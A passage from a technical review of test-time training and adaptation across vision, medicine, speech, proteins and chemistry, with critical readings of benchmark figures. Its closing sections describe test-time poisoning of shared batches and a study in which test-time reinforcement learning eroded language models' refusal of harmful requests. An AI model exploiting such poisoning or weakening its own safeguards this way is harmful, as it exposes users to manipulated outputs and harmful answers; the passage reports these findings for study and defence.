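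*WAM-TTT* (2026) is closer to the kind of adaptation described in earlier sections. Its robot model predicts future video as well as actions. At test time, it trains only the fast weights on video of a person doing the task, partly by predicting how the video continues.

### World models that learn the current maze

An agent can also store an episode in its ordinary weights, without special layers. Burchi and colleagues kept training their maze-playing agents during each episode. These agents see only their immediate surroundings, so they have to remember where the coloured targets are. Training during the episode helped most where the agent's built-in memory was weakest. In the largest two-dimensional maze, it raised the score of DreamerV3, whose memory is a recurrent network, from 46.2 to 185.0, and that of TWISTER, which uses attention, from 72.0 to 240.1.

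The world models became more accurate too. For the best agent, R2I, a measure of the difference between predicted and actual internal states fell from 52.0 to 13.8. The benefit grew as the agent collected more experience. In the largest three-dimensional maze, after 4,000 steps, R2I was earning 53.7% more reward per step with the updates than without them.

Burchi and colleagues cite the success of test-time training under distribution shift as part of their motivation, but they present the result as long-term memory, and the experiments support that description. The test mazes are new but come from the same random generator as the training mazes. The agent starts each episode without knowing the maze's layout, which it can learn only by exploring.

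## Uses in medicine, speech and the natural sciences

Distribution shift is common in medicine, speech and the natural sciences. A hospital buys a new scanner, someone dictates a message on a noisy street, or a biologist studies a protein with few known relatives. Labelling data from the new conditions usually requires an expert or an experiment.

### Medical images

Segmentation networks, which outline organs or tumours in medical images, often do worse at a new hospital, where the scanners, staining methods and patients differ. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, compared 20 methods on seven types of image. For each type, they trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on one dataset and tested it on another. For brain tumours, they trained on 1,350 MRI cases and tested on 60 from sub-Saharan Africa.

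The methods fall into four families, with five methods in each. Input methods make the new image look more like the training images. Feature methods align the network's internal signals with those from training. Output methods train on the network's own predictions, for instance by minimising their entropy. Prior methods use expectations about shapes or class frequencies. The table gives each family's average Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

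| Image type | Frozen, original source | Frozen, new source | Input | Feature | Output | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, brain tumours | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.641 | 0.627 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| CT, liver | 0.895 | 0.660 | 0.716 | 0.687 | 0.724 | 0.697 |
| Retina photographs | 0.955 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.898 |
| Ultrasound, thyroid nodules | 0.722 | 0.481 | 0.576 | 0.554 | 0.524 | 0.578 |
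| Pathology slides, bowel tissue | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.793 | 0.801 | 0.798 |
| Skin images, melanoma | 0.928 | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.840 | 0.861 | 0.853 |
| Chest X-rays, lungs | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.919 | 0.928 | 0.929 |

In Yu and colleagues' results, three of the four families of methods did worse than the frozen network on pathology slides. On skin images, the feature family did worse and the prior family fell short by less than 0.001. These results contradict their statement that every family beat the frozen network on every type of image. All 20 individual methods improved the Dice score on CT, but only nine did on skin images and six on pathology slides.

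The input family did best overall, but much of its lead comes from one method, SFDA-FSM, which changes the low-frequency part of an image to match the style of the training data. On pathology slides, the other four input methods averaged 0.796, below the frozen network. On ultrasound, SFDA-FSM raised the score from 0.481 to 0.833. That is well above the 0.722 the network scored on images from its original source, so the result needs independent replication. Input methods mostly leave the network's weights unchanged, which makes them TTA but not TTT.

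Among the methods that train the network, SmaRT raised the ultrasound score to 0.796 but had the lowest score of all 20 methods on pathology slides, 0.739. Tent improved the Dice score, which measures overlap, on six of the seven image types. On CT, it improved the overlap but made the outlines less accurate. HD95, which measures how far the predicted boundary is from the true one, rose from 13.9 to 23.1.

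A hospital without labelled images has no validation set for choosing the learning rate, the number of steps or the layers to update. Yu and colleagues say that results are highly sensitive to these choices, but they did not measure the effect. They attribute some of the failures on retina photographs partly to poor learning rates, so some methods may have scored lower on the benchmark because of their settings.

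### Predicting the need for a ventilator

Intensive-care records also differ between hospitals, because hospitals treat different patients and record care differently. Lu and Nemati cite a respiratory-failure model whose AUC fell by about 12% at another hospital. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it.

Their own method, AdaTTT, predicts whether a patient will need mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. It has two auxiliary tasks: reconstructing the patient's whole record and filling in measurements that have been replaced with other values. AdaTTT replaces a measurement more often if it matters more to the ventilation prediction. The importance of measurement $j$ is

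$$I_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial x_{ij}}\,x_{ij}\right|,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is its value for patient $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted risk. Rescaling these scores to run from 0 to 1 gives the masking probabilities. Another term in the loss pulls the patient's features towards four typical patterns learned in training, which limits overfitting to one unusual reading. The system takes five gradient steps on the encoder for each input and then restores the source model.

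Lu and Nemati trained the model on 24,943 intensive-care stays at one hospital, 5.2% of which led to ventilation. The table gives AUC in percent.

| Test set | Stays | Ventilated | Frozen | AdaTTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, next six months | 1,835 | 104 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Second hospital | 2,564 | 141 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| MIMIC-IV, a public database | 2,069 | 244 | 75.3 | 77.2 |

The gains are small, and the reported error margins of less than 0.1 points reflect only variation between repeated runs on the same patients. With 104 ventilated patients, an AUC of 84% has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. The error in the difference between the two models should be smaller, since both were tested on the same patients, but the study does not report it. Still, AdaTTT did better than most existing adaptation methods. At each of the two hospitals, seven of the eight scored below the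 frozen model.

The predicted risks also became slightly more accurate. At the first hospital, the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome) fell from 0.089 to 0.086. But if the score counts each stay once, giving every patient the average risk of 5.7% would score 0.053, which is lower and so better. In that case, the model would be useful for ranking patients, but its predicted risks would not be reliable as probabilities.

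When Lu and Nemati carried the weights over from one patient to the next, performance on MIMIC-IV and at the second hospital rose at first and then gradually declined.

### Speech recognition

Accents, microphones and background noise change the sound of speech. Lin, Li and Lee (2022) were the first to adapt a speech recogniser to a single utterance, in *Listen, Adapt, Better WER*. They measured word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

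SUTA, a method from Lin and colleagues, adapts a speech recogniser to a single utterance. The recogniser divides the audio into short frames and assigns each frame probabilities over the possible characters, plus a "blank" for no new character. SUTA lowers the average entropy over the frames, so one utterance serves as a batch, whereas an image classifier makes only one prediction per image and would need several images to form one. SUTA ignores frames where the blank is the most likely output, because these would otherwise dominate the loss. A second loss term discourages the model from confusing characters with one another.

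Plain entropy minimisation gives uncertain frames more influence than confident ones. Suppose each frame has two possible characters, and the leading character's logit is higher by 0.4 in one frame and by 5 in another, so the leading characters have probabilities of 60% and 99.3%. The entropy gradients have sizes of 0.096 and 0.033. SUTA divides the logits by 2.5 before computing the probabilities. This changes the gradient sizes to 0.016 and 0.084, giving more influence to the confident frame, which is more likely to be right.

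With this smoothing, SUTA reduced WER on the noisy recordings of the CHiME-3 dataset from 31.2% to 25.0%, compared with 29.9% without it. SUTA takes ten gradient steps per utterance and then resets. It also reduced WER from 36.8% to 31.2% on recordings by volunteers, and from 8.6% to 7.3% on audiobooks similar to the training data. RASR, a frozen model with three times as many transformer layers, did slightly better than SUTA on these two sets, scoring 29.9% and 6.8%.

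Newer recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper write the transcript one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An update therefore changes which transcripts the model is likely to produce as well as its confidence in each token. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, derive a gradient that covers both effects:

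$$\nabla H=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat H(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)+\nabla\hat H(y)\big].$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of transcript $y$, and $\hat H(y)$ is the sum of the entropies at its tokens. In a gradient descent step, the first term makes low-entropy transcripts more likely, and the second makes the model more confident at each token. Earlier speech methods generally used only the second term.

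Huang and colleagues compute the loss on 16 possible transcripts at each of ten steps, update only the normalisation layers, and reset them after each utterance. They obtain the transcripts either by random sampling or by beam search, which extends several promising partial transcripts at once. The table gives the average word error rate (WER) in percent for the "base" version of Whisper, one of its smaller models.

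| Recordings | Frozen | Second term only | Both terms, random samples | Both terms, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with ten kinds of noise | 22.5 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| English with six foreign accents | 19.4 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 16.2 |
| Seven other languages | 24.6 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 22.6 |

In one recording, adaptation corrected "in a fleet and agent" to "an athlete and a giant". In another, it stopped the model from repeating the same number over and over.

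Beam search with frozen weights gives some of the improvement in the last column without any training. Huang and colleagues tested it on six of the conditions. Adaptation did better on five of them, but the search alone gave between 39% and 63% of the improvement there. On Polish, the search alone did better, with a WER of 22.1% compared with 23.2% for adaptation. Using a larger model helped far more than adapting the base model. With Gaussian noise, the adapted base model had a WER of 23.2%, while the frozen "small" version, one size up, had 16.5% and the frozen "large" version had 8.5%. Adapting the large version reduced its WER to 7.6%.

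*Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) adapts the speech recogniser Whisper without relying on Whisper's own confidence. The rewards come from CLAP, a separate model that scores how well a text matches a sound. This reduced the word error rate on noisy and accented speech.

Niu and colleagues describe two extensions of SUTA, CSUTA and DSUTA, for noise that persists from one utterance to the next. Both pair a slow model, which accumulates what successive utterances have in common, with a fast one, which adapts to the current utterance. *Test-time adaptation for speech enhancement with an autoregressive speech prior* (2026) presents a method for speech enhancement, the removal of noise from recordings. The method adapts a network on one second of noisy speech and then uses it to clean the whole recording. It restores the original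 weights for each recording because continued updates would eventually make the output independent of the input.

### Protein structure and the effects of mutations

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Protein language models learn from large collections of these chains by predicting hidden amino acids, and other networks use the resulting features to predict the protein's structure. The predictions are often poor for proteins with few known relatives. *One protein is all you need* (2024) introduces ProteinTTT, which continues the language model's training on the one protein of interest:

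$$\ell(x;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_M\Big[\sum_{i\in M}-\log p(x_i\mid x_{\setminus M};\theta)\Big].$$

Here $M$ is a random set of hidden positions, often 15% of the chain, and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the chain without them. For the largest models, ProteinTTT trains LoRA matrices. It leaves the structure network unchanged and resets the language model to its original weights before the next protein.

There is no validation set for a single protein, but some structure networks output a score, called pLDDT, that estimates how accurate their prediction is. ProteinTTT can take 30 steps, predict a structure after each one, and keep the version with the highest pLDDT. This makes the choice of learning rate less critical. Most of the medical methods lack such a safeguard.

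The main structure test used 18 proteins that the structure predictor ESMFold had found difficult. ProteinTTT raised ESMFold's average TM-score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is a perfect match, from 0.465 to 0.505. It clearly improved seven structures and made two moderately worse. In a separate example, the TM-score rose from 0.29 to 0.92 after seven training steps. Again, part of the average gain did not require training. Making the same number of predictions with frozen weights, from randomly masked copies of the chain, raised the average to 0.486.

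ProteinTTT also improved predictions for 115 of 175 sets of antibody loops, the parts that bind to viruses and other targets. The largest application was to a database of 351,242 viral proteins, where only 55% of the existing AlphaFold2 structures had a pLDDT above 70. For each protein, the researchers compared the existing structure with new ones from ESMFold and kept the one with the highest pLDDT. Frozen ESMFold produced a better-scoring structure for 10% of the proteins, compared with 19% for ESMFold with ProteinTTT.

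These viral results depend on pLDDT, the network's estimate of its own accuracy. The researchers found a correlation of 0.875 between pLDDT and accuracy, but they measured accuracy against confident AlphaFold2 predictions. pLDDT may be less reliable for proteins without such predictions, which are the ones that most need a new structure.

A related task is to rank mutations by how much they help or harm a protein's function. The ProteinGym benchmark contains 2.5 million mutations in 186 proteins, and its score is the rank correlation between predictions and experimental results. ProteinTTT raised the score of the 35-million-parameter ESM2 language model from 0.321 to 0.341. The 650-million-parameter version improved only from 0.414 to 0.415. ProSST, the best model in the comparison, rose from 0.507 to 0.509, a record at the time. The benefit was greatest for proteins with few known relatives.

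### Forces between atoms

Chemists simulate molecules by repeatedly calculating the force on each atom and moving the atoms slightly. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train networks called machine-learning force fields to imitate them. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025) examined four large such models in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*. They found that errors were two to ten times larger on structures with unusual sizes, forces or arrangements of atoms.

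This field has a convenient source of training labels. Simple physical models and small machine-learning models can estimate energies and forces for thousands of structures per second on an ordinary processor. The estimates are rough, but they concern the same quantities that the force field has to predict. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan use them as follows:

1. Train an encoder and an auxiliary head to reproduce the cheap estimates.
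2. Freeze the encoder and train a main head on accurate quantum-mechanical labels.
3. For a new molecule, compute the cheap estimates and update the encoder to fit them, with both heads frozen.
4. Predict the forces with the updated encoder and the main head.

On 10,000 molecules absent from training, test-time training (TTT) reduced the average force error of GemNet-T, an existing network design, from 22.9 to 19.9 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström). The error on familiar kinds of molecules was 12.9 meV/Å, so TTT closed about 30% of the gap. The error fell slightly for most molecules and a lot for some.

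Another method leaves the model's weights unchanged. Force fields treat atoms within a certain distance as neighbours, and this method adjusts that distance so that the pattern of connections resembles those in training. It lowered the error of MACE-OFF, a large pretrained force field, only from 26.75 to 26.0.

The practical benefit of test-time training is clearer in simulations than in average errors. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan trained a model on aspirin, benzene and uracil and used it to simulate toluene and naphthalene. Without adaptation, the simulations became unstable, even with time steps 5,000 times shorter. After test-time training, they were stable and reproduced the correct distribution of distances between atoms.

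TTT can also reduce, but not eliminate, the need for accurate labels. An ordinary GemNet-T had to be fine-tuned on half of the available quantum-mechanical data to match the 12.9 error on the new molecules, while a model that had first gone through TTT needed only 5%.

### Learning what causes what

Causal discovery is the task of working out from data which variables influence which others. Experiments that disturb some variables help, but researchers do not always know exactly what an experiment changed. One approach is to train a classifier on simulated datasets whose causal graphs are known, but it may fail if the real data differ from the simulated data.

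Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data*, generate the simulations from the test dataset itself. Their method, TICL, starts with a rough causal graph from an existing algorithm. It then repeatedly adds, removes or reverses a link and re-estimates the probabilities in the new graph from the test data. It accepts the change with probability

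$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\frac{\text{score}(G_{\text{new}})}{\text{score}(G_{\text{old}})}\right),$$

where the score measures how well a graph fits the data. A change that halves the score therefore has a 50% chance of acceptance, which lets the search explore a range of plausible graphs. Each accepted graph generates an artificial dataset, and because TICL knows the graph behind it, the dataset comes with correct labels.

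TICL uses 400 of these graphs to train two classifiers, one to detect whether two variables are linked and the other to help find the directions of the links. It then applies them to the original data. The classifiers are new sets of decision trees, so TICL is not TTT in the strict sense, although Chen and colleagues use the term.

On data simulated from 14 benchmark networks, TICL averaged an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for JCI-BLIP, an algorithm that can supply TICL's starting graph. F1 combines the share of predicted links that are right with the share of true links found. TICL did worse than JCI-BLIP on three of the larger networks, scoring 0.63 against 0.70 on one of them. It was best or tied for best on all 14 networks at identifying which variables the experiments had disturbed.

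The nearest equivalent to a frozen model is the same pair of classifiers trained on random graphs. This pair did worse than classifiers trained on graphs fitted to the test data, which suggests that part of the gain comes from adapting the training data.

### What the successful cases share

The methods that succeeded most clearly used a training signal close to the main task. For force fields, the training signal comes from estimates that take little compute and describe the same forces that the model has to predict. ProteinTTT repeats the task from which the language model learned its features, and AdaTTT concentrates on the measurements that matter for ventilation. In these fields, a single input can also contain a lot of training data. An utterance has many frames, a protein has many amino acids to hide, and a molecule can take many shapes. The gains tended to be largest where the frozen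 model did badly, and most of the successful methods restored the source model before the next case.

Test-time training also suits scientific work because a biologist studying one protein can usually wait while a model adapts, and can check an important prediction in the laboratory. A doctor using a ventilation warning has less time, and a bad update has more serious consequences.

None of these studies tested adaptation in routine use. The medical studies used stored images and records, the speech studies used recorded benchmarks, and the causal-discovery tests used simulated data. The viral structures come closest to practical use because other researchers could use them directly, but experiments have not yet confirmed most of them.

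Lu and Nemati describe AdaTTT as a research prototype that would need prospective evaluation, safety monitoring and regulatory review. They also cite a study of Composer, a deployed model that predicts sepsis. After two emergency departments introduced it, staff followed the recommended treatment more often and fewer patients died in hospital. The study compared periods before and after the introduction, so other changes may have contributed, but it measured patient outcomes. Tests on stored records can't show how doctors would respond to an adapted prediction, or whether their response would help.

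## How repeated updates damage a model, and the remedies

Many online methods improve a model at first but later damage it, as happened with Lu and Nemati's ventilation model. Early updates fit the model to the new conditions, but later ones compound its errors.

### How a classifier collapses

With a loss that rewards confidence, as in Tent, the damage builds up in a loop:

1. Conditions change, and the model misclassifies some inputs.
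2. The update treats every prediction as a target, so it makes the wrong ones more confident along with the right ones.
3. All inputs share the updated weights, so other inputs also move towards the wrongly favoured classes.
4. The next batch contains more of these errors, and they become the next targets.
5. Eventually the model assigns almost everything to a few classes. The loss is then close to its minimum, so nothing pushes the model back.

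The loop can start even if every prediction is right. Suppose a batch has three cats with a logit of +1 and two dogs with a logit of −1, and the update can change only a shift $b$ added to all five logits. Each image pulls $b$ in the direction that makes its own prediction more confident. The five pulls are equally strong at first, but three are upward and two are downward, so $b$ rises. The net pull grows from 0.20 at $b=0$ to 0.63 at $b=1$, where the dogs reach the boundary between the classes. Beyond that point the model classifies the dogs as cats, and all five images pull $b$ upward. The net pull peaks at about 0.80, then falls to 0.19 by $b=5$ because very confident predictions have almost no gradient.

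Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, observed a similar rise and fall in the gradients of a ResNet-50 adapting to images with Gaussian noise. At the highest severity, the gradients suddenly grew and then shrank almost to zero as the network began to assign every image to the same class. At the middle severity, the gradients stayed steady and the network did not collapse.

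### Streams dominated by one class

Test inputs that arrive close together tend to share a class. A car on a motorway encounters mostly other cars, and a motion sensor worn at night records hours of sleep. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) showed that this temporal correlation can make adapting the model much worse than leaving it unchanged.

A batch dominated by one class damages the model in two ways. First, recomputing the normalisation statistics removes whatever the images in the batch have in common. In a varied batch that may be fog, but in a batch of cars it includes the features that identify a car. Second, the gradient steps then favour the dominant class, as in the example with cats and dogs.

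The table gives error rates in percent. The last three columns are real streams: street scenes with added rain, movements recorded by body-worn sensors, and everyday behaviour recorded by phones.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, random order | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | Driving | Body sensors | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 42.3 | 42.3 | 12.3 | 62.6 | 50.2 |
| Refreshed statistics | 21.6 | 73.4 | 35.4 | 68.6 | 56.0 |
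| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 39.6 | 64.1 | 56.0 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 | 11.3 | 61.0 | 50.7 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 10.9 | 51.0 | 45.4 |

Most of the damage on correlated CIFAR-10-C comes from refreshing the statistics, since Tent's gradient steps add only three points to the error.

Gong and colleagues' method, NOTE, changes both parts. Its normalisation layer uses the training statistics unless an image's own statistics differ from them by more than chance would explain, and then corrects only for the excess. For example, if a channel has a training mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and the image has 64 positions, the default tolerance is $4\times1/\sqrt{64}=0.5$. The layer therefore uses the training mean of 0 for an image with a mean of 0.3, and 0.4 for an image with a mean of 0.9. For the gradient steps, NOTE keeps a memory of 64 past inputs, balanced across the predicted classes, and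 trains on those instead of the latest batch.

The new normalisation layer has to be in place during the original training, so NOTE can't adapt a model trained without it. The layer also provides most of the benefit. Without the memory or any gradient steps, it cut the error on correlated CIFAR-10-C from 42.3% to 24.6%. On the driving data, NOTE's lead over the frozen model is smaller than the variation between runs.

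### Filtering inputs and restraining the weights

EATA tries to prevent harmful updates by selecting which images to train on. Niu and colleagues found that training on the images with the most uncertain predictions could reduce accuracy, so EATA skips any image whose prediction entropy $E$ exceeds a threshold $E_0$. It weights the others by $e^{E_0-E}$. With 1,000 classes the usual threshold is 2.76, so an image with an entropy of 0.76 gets a weight of 7.4 and one with 2.66 gets 1.1. EATA also skips images whose predictions closely resemble the running average of earlier ones, which saves computation and should also limit the influence of a dominant class.

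Adapting to damaged images can also make a model worse on ordinary ones, which is known as forgetting. Real streams contain both kinds, so EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the source model:

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{o})^2 .$$

Here $\theta_i^{o}$ is the original value of weight $i$, and $\omega_i$ is its estimated Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight. Important weights therefore stay close to their original values, while the rest can move more freely.

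Some confident predictions still produce large, harmful gradients. SAR, the method from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, keeps EATA's entropy filter and tries to make the model less sensitive to the bad updates that remain. It minimises the highest entropy found within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} E(x;\theta+\epsilon).$$

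SAR takes a small step uphill on the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours flat regions of the loss, where a bad update changes the predictions less than it would in sharp ones. As a last resort, SAR restores the source model if the running average of the entropy falls too low, since a collapsed model is extremely confident.

Niu and colleagues also recommend networks with group or layer normalisation, which don't mix statistics between images. These networks are steadier when batches are small, contain several kinds of corruption or have unbalanced classes, but they can still collapse. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which extends SAR, reports that under such conditions a transformer's accuracy with plain entropy minimisation ranged from 1.4% on one corruption to 76.1% on another. Filtering and seeking flat minima together kept the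 gradients in a normal range, apart from a few failures on snow and frost.

### Averaged teachers and random restoration

CoTTA, which *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced, takes its training targets from a second, slower copy of the model. *AR-TTA* (2023) describes the same basic arrangement. A student and a teacher start with identical weights. The student trains to match the teacher's predictions, and the teacher then moves slightly towards the student:

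$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}.$$

If $\alpha=0.999$, only a thousandth of a bad student update reaches the teacher, so the next targets barely change. According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of an image when the source model has low confidence in its prediction for that image.

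To limit forgetting, CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. After 1,000 steps, it has reset about 63% of them at least once.

Averaging removes errors that vary from batch to batch, but if the student keeps drifting in one direction, the teacher drifts too. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that several newer methods with averaged teachers decline over long runs. The decline occurred on drawings and other changes of style as well as on artificial corruptions.

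### Continually changing corruptions and periodic resets

Researchers used to test long-run stability by joining the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C into one stream of 750,000 images. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider et al., 2023) argues that this stream is too short to show whether a declining method will level off or collapse. The corruptions also change abruptly and differ greatly in difficulty, which makes the accuracy curves hard to read.

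Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to each image. One fades as the other strengthens, in severity steps of 0.25, and then a third replaces the first. To keep the difficulty constant, Press and colleagues measured the accuracy of a frozen ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every combination of corruptions and severities. Each stream follows a path on which that network's accuracy stays close to 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard). Each level has nine streams of 7.5 million images, with different orders and speeds of change.

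The RDumb paper compared existing methods with its own very simple one, which uses EATA's filtered loss without the penalty and restores the source model every 1,000 batches. The table gives accuracy in percent with a ResNet-50.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Refreshed statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
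| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the shorter stream, CoTTA and EATA without its penalty look useful. On CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard, both end up less accurate than the frozen model, which is how Press and colleagues define collapse. Full EATA was the only earlier method with gradient steps that stayed above the frozen ResNet-50 throughout, but on a vision transformer it reached only 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% for the frozen model. Refreshing the statistics, which carries nothing over between batches, was more reliable than most of the methods that train.

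RDumb works because the model adapts faster than it decays. On held-out corruptions, accuracy with the filtered loss peaked after about 200 batches and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The interval between resets is not critical. In the tuning experiments, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 batches and 46.4% with one every 2,000, but 42.1% with one every 125. EATA's penalty prevents collapse but also slows learning, which explains why EATA did worse than its unpenalised version on the shorter stream.

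Resets don't guarantee an improvement over the frozen model. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer scored 9.3% frozen and 8.0% with RDumb. A better source model can also help more than adaptation. On CCC-Medium, the frozen vision transformer scored 42.0%, higher than any adapted ResNet-50 in the table.

A CCC stream lasts about 117,000 batches of 64 images, but collapse is not inevitable over shorter periods. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran Tent and EATA without a reset for 256 batches of changing corruptions and found no sign of collapse.

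### Choosing when and what to reset

A full reset on a fixed schedule may come too late to prevent damage, or may discard a model that was working well. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) found that about 40% of RDumb's resets on CCC-Hard reduced accuracy. These resets lowered it by an average of 11.55 percentage points, and the model then needed an average of 214 batches to recover.

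Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), published in March 2026, watches how concentrated the predictions are. For each batch it averages the logits over all the images, converts the result to class probabilities $\hat p$, and computes

$$C_t=\sum_c \hat p_c\log\hat p_c .$$

This is the entropy with its sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, its value is −6.9 if the probability is spread evenly over all of them, −2.3 if it is spread evenly over ten, and 0 if one class has all of it.

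ASR compares $C_t$ with a running average of its past values, $\bar C_{t-1}$, and resets when $C_t>\bar C_{t-1}$. After each reset, ASR sets the average to a high value, which then falls gradually and gives the model time to adapt. If the stream really contains few classes, the average, and therefore the reset threshold, settles at a higher level.

The excess also determines how much of the network to reset:

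$$r_t=r_0+\lambda_r\,(C_t-\bar C_{t-1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the share of layers, up to a maximum of 100%. ASR resets the layers nearest the output first, because earlier research found that wrong labels damage those layers first. Suppose that $r_0=0.2$, $\lambda_r=0.6$, the running average is −4.0 and the latest batch gives −3.5. Then $r_t$ is 0.5, and in a network with 15 layers the last eight return to their original weights. A further penalty draws important weights towards their averages from earlier in the stream, so that a reset loses less of what the model had learned.

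Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between concentration and accuracy. They don't discuss the sign, but high concentration is supposed to indicate low accuracy, so 0.88 is presumably the size of a negative correlation. They measured it on CCC-Hard with the unpenalised version of EATA, which they chose because it collapses clearly, so the correlation may be weaker for a more stable method.

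The next table gives their accuracy figures for a ResNet-50. ROID, which corrects for class frequencies, also mixes some of the source model's weights back into the adapted model to protect it.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
| CoTTA | 17.50 | 9.83 | 1.52 |
| SAR | 37.94 | 22.25 | 2.03 |
| EATA | 49.52 | 39.19 | 0.82 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |
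| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 |

The headline result, a 44.12% gain on CCC-Hard, is relative to the 15.41% accuracy of ROID with periodic resets and amounts to 6.8 percentage points. The adapted model still misclassifies nearly four images in five. With a vision transformer, which scores 14.83% without adaptation, ASR reached 28.09% and periodic resets 25.72%, a relative gain of only 9%. Lim and colleagues also chose ASR's settings using a small part of CCC-Hard, the difficulty level where ASR gained most.

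Such rankings are fragile. EATA scored 8.7% on CCC-Hard in Press and colleagues' experiments but 0.82% when Lim and colleagues reran it in a shared code base, while RDumb's score hardly changed.

Adapting when to reset and selecting which layers to reset both improve ASR's accuracy. In one CCC-Hard run, ASR scored 21.36%. Replacing the adaptive timing with a fixed schedule reduced this to 17.16%, and resetting every layer each time reduced it to 15.99%. Partial resets also help when conditions return. Over 20 passes through the same four corruptions, ROID with ASR improved from 35.66% to 42.96%, while ROID with periodic resets scored between 35% and 36% on both the first and last passes.

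The concentration measure can't distinguish a collapsing model from a batch that happens to contain few classes. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset helps in either case, because an unbalanced batch also produces a biased update. In a test on an easier stream, lowering the threshold caused more false alarms but improved accuracy.

### Malicious inputs

Adaptation also lets one user cause errors on another user's images. Images in the same batch share normalisation statistics and the resulting update, so one person's manipulated images can affect the model's predictions for everyone else in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) measures this harm as the error rate on ordinary users' images. This can't happen with a frozen model that processes each image separately.

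In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), a few manipulated inputs quickly reduced the accuracy of models that had already adapted to clean ones. Clean inputs afterwards restored only part of the lost accuracy, bringing one model back to 64.47%.

*MedBN* (2024) tested a range of adaptation methods and found that earlier defences had limited effect. Its own defence replaces the mean in batch normalisation layers with the median, and works with most methods that use these layers. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the mean is 22 and the median is 3, so one extreme input has much less influence on the median. Restoring the source model after every batch would stop the damage from spreading to later batches, but would not prevent it within the batch itself.

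### Safety behaviour in language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and test-time training changes the weights this behaviour depends on. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of TTRL on five small Qwen and Llama models. TTRL rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

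Training on mathematics problems alone barely changed the rate of harmful answers in most tests. The rate rose when Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary, harmless instructions to the problems. On one set of harmful requests, it went from 4% to 20% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 27% to 38% for the smallest Qwen model, but only from 1% to 3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers argue that rewarding a model for following instructions makes it more willing to follow harmful ones too.

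The mixture also reduced the benefit for mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 22.0% before training, 31.5% after training on the problems alone, and 16.9% after training on the mixture. When the training data contained harmful requests instead, most of the models refused more often, because refusal was already their most common response and the majority vote strengthened it. One model that usually complied with a particular set of requests became more compliant.

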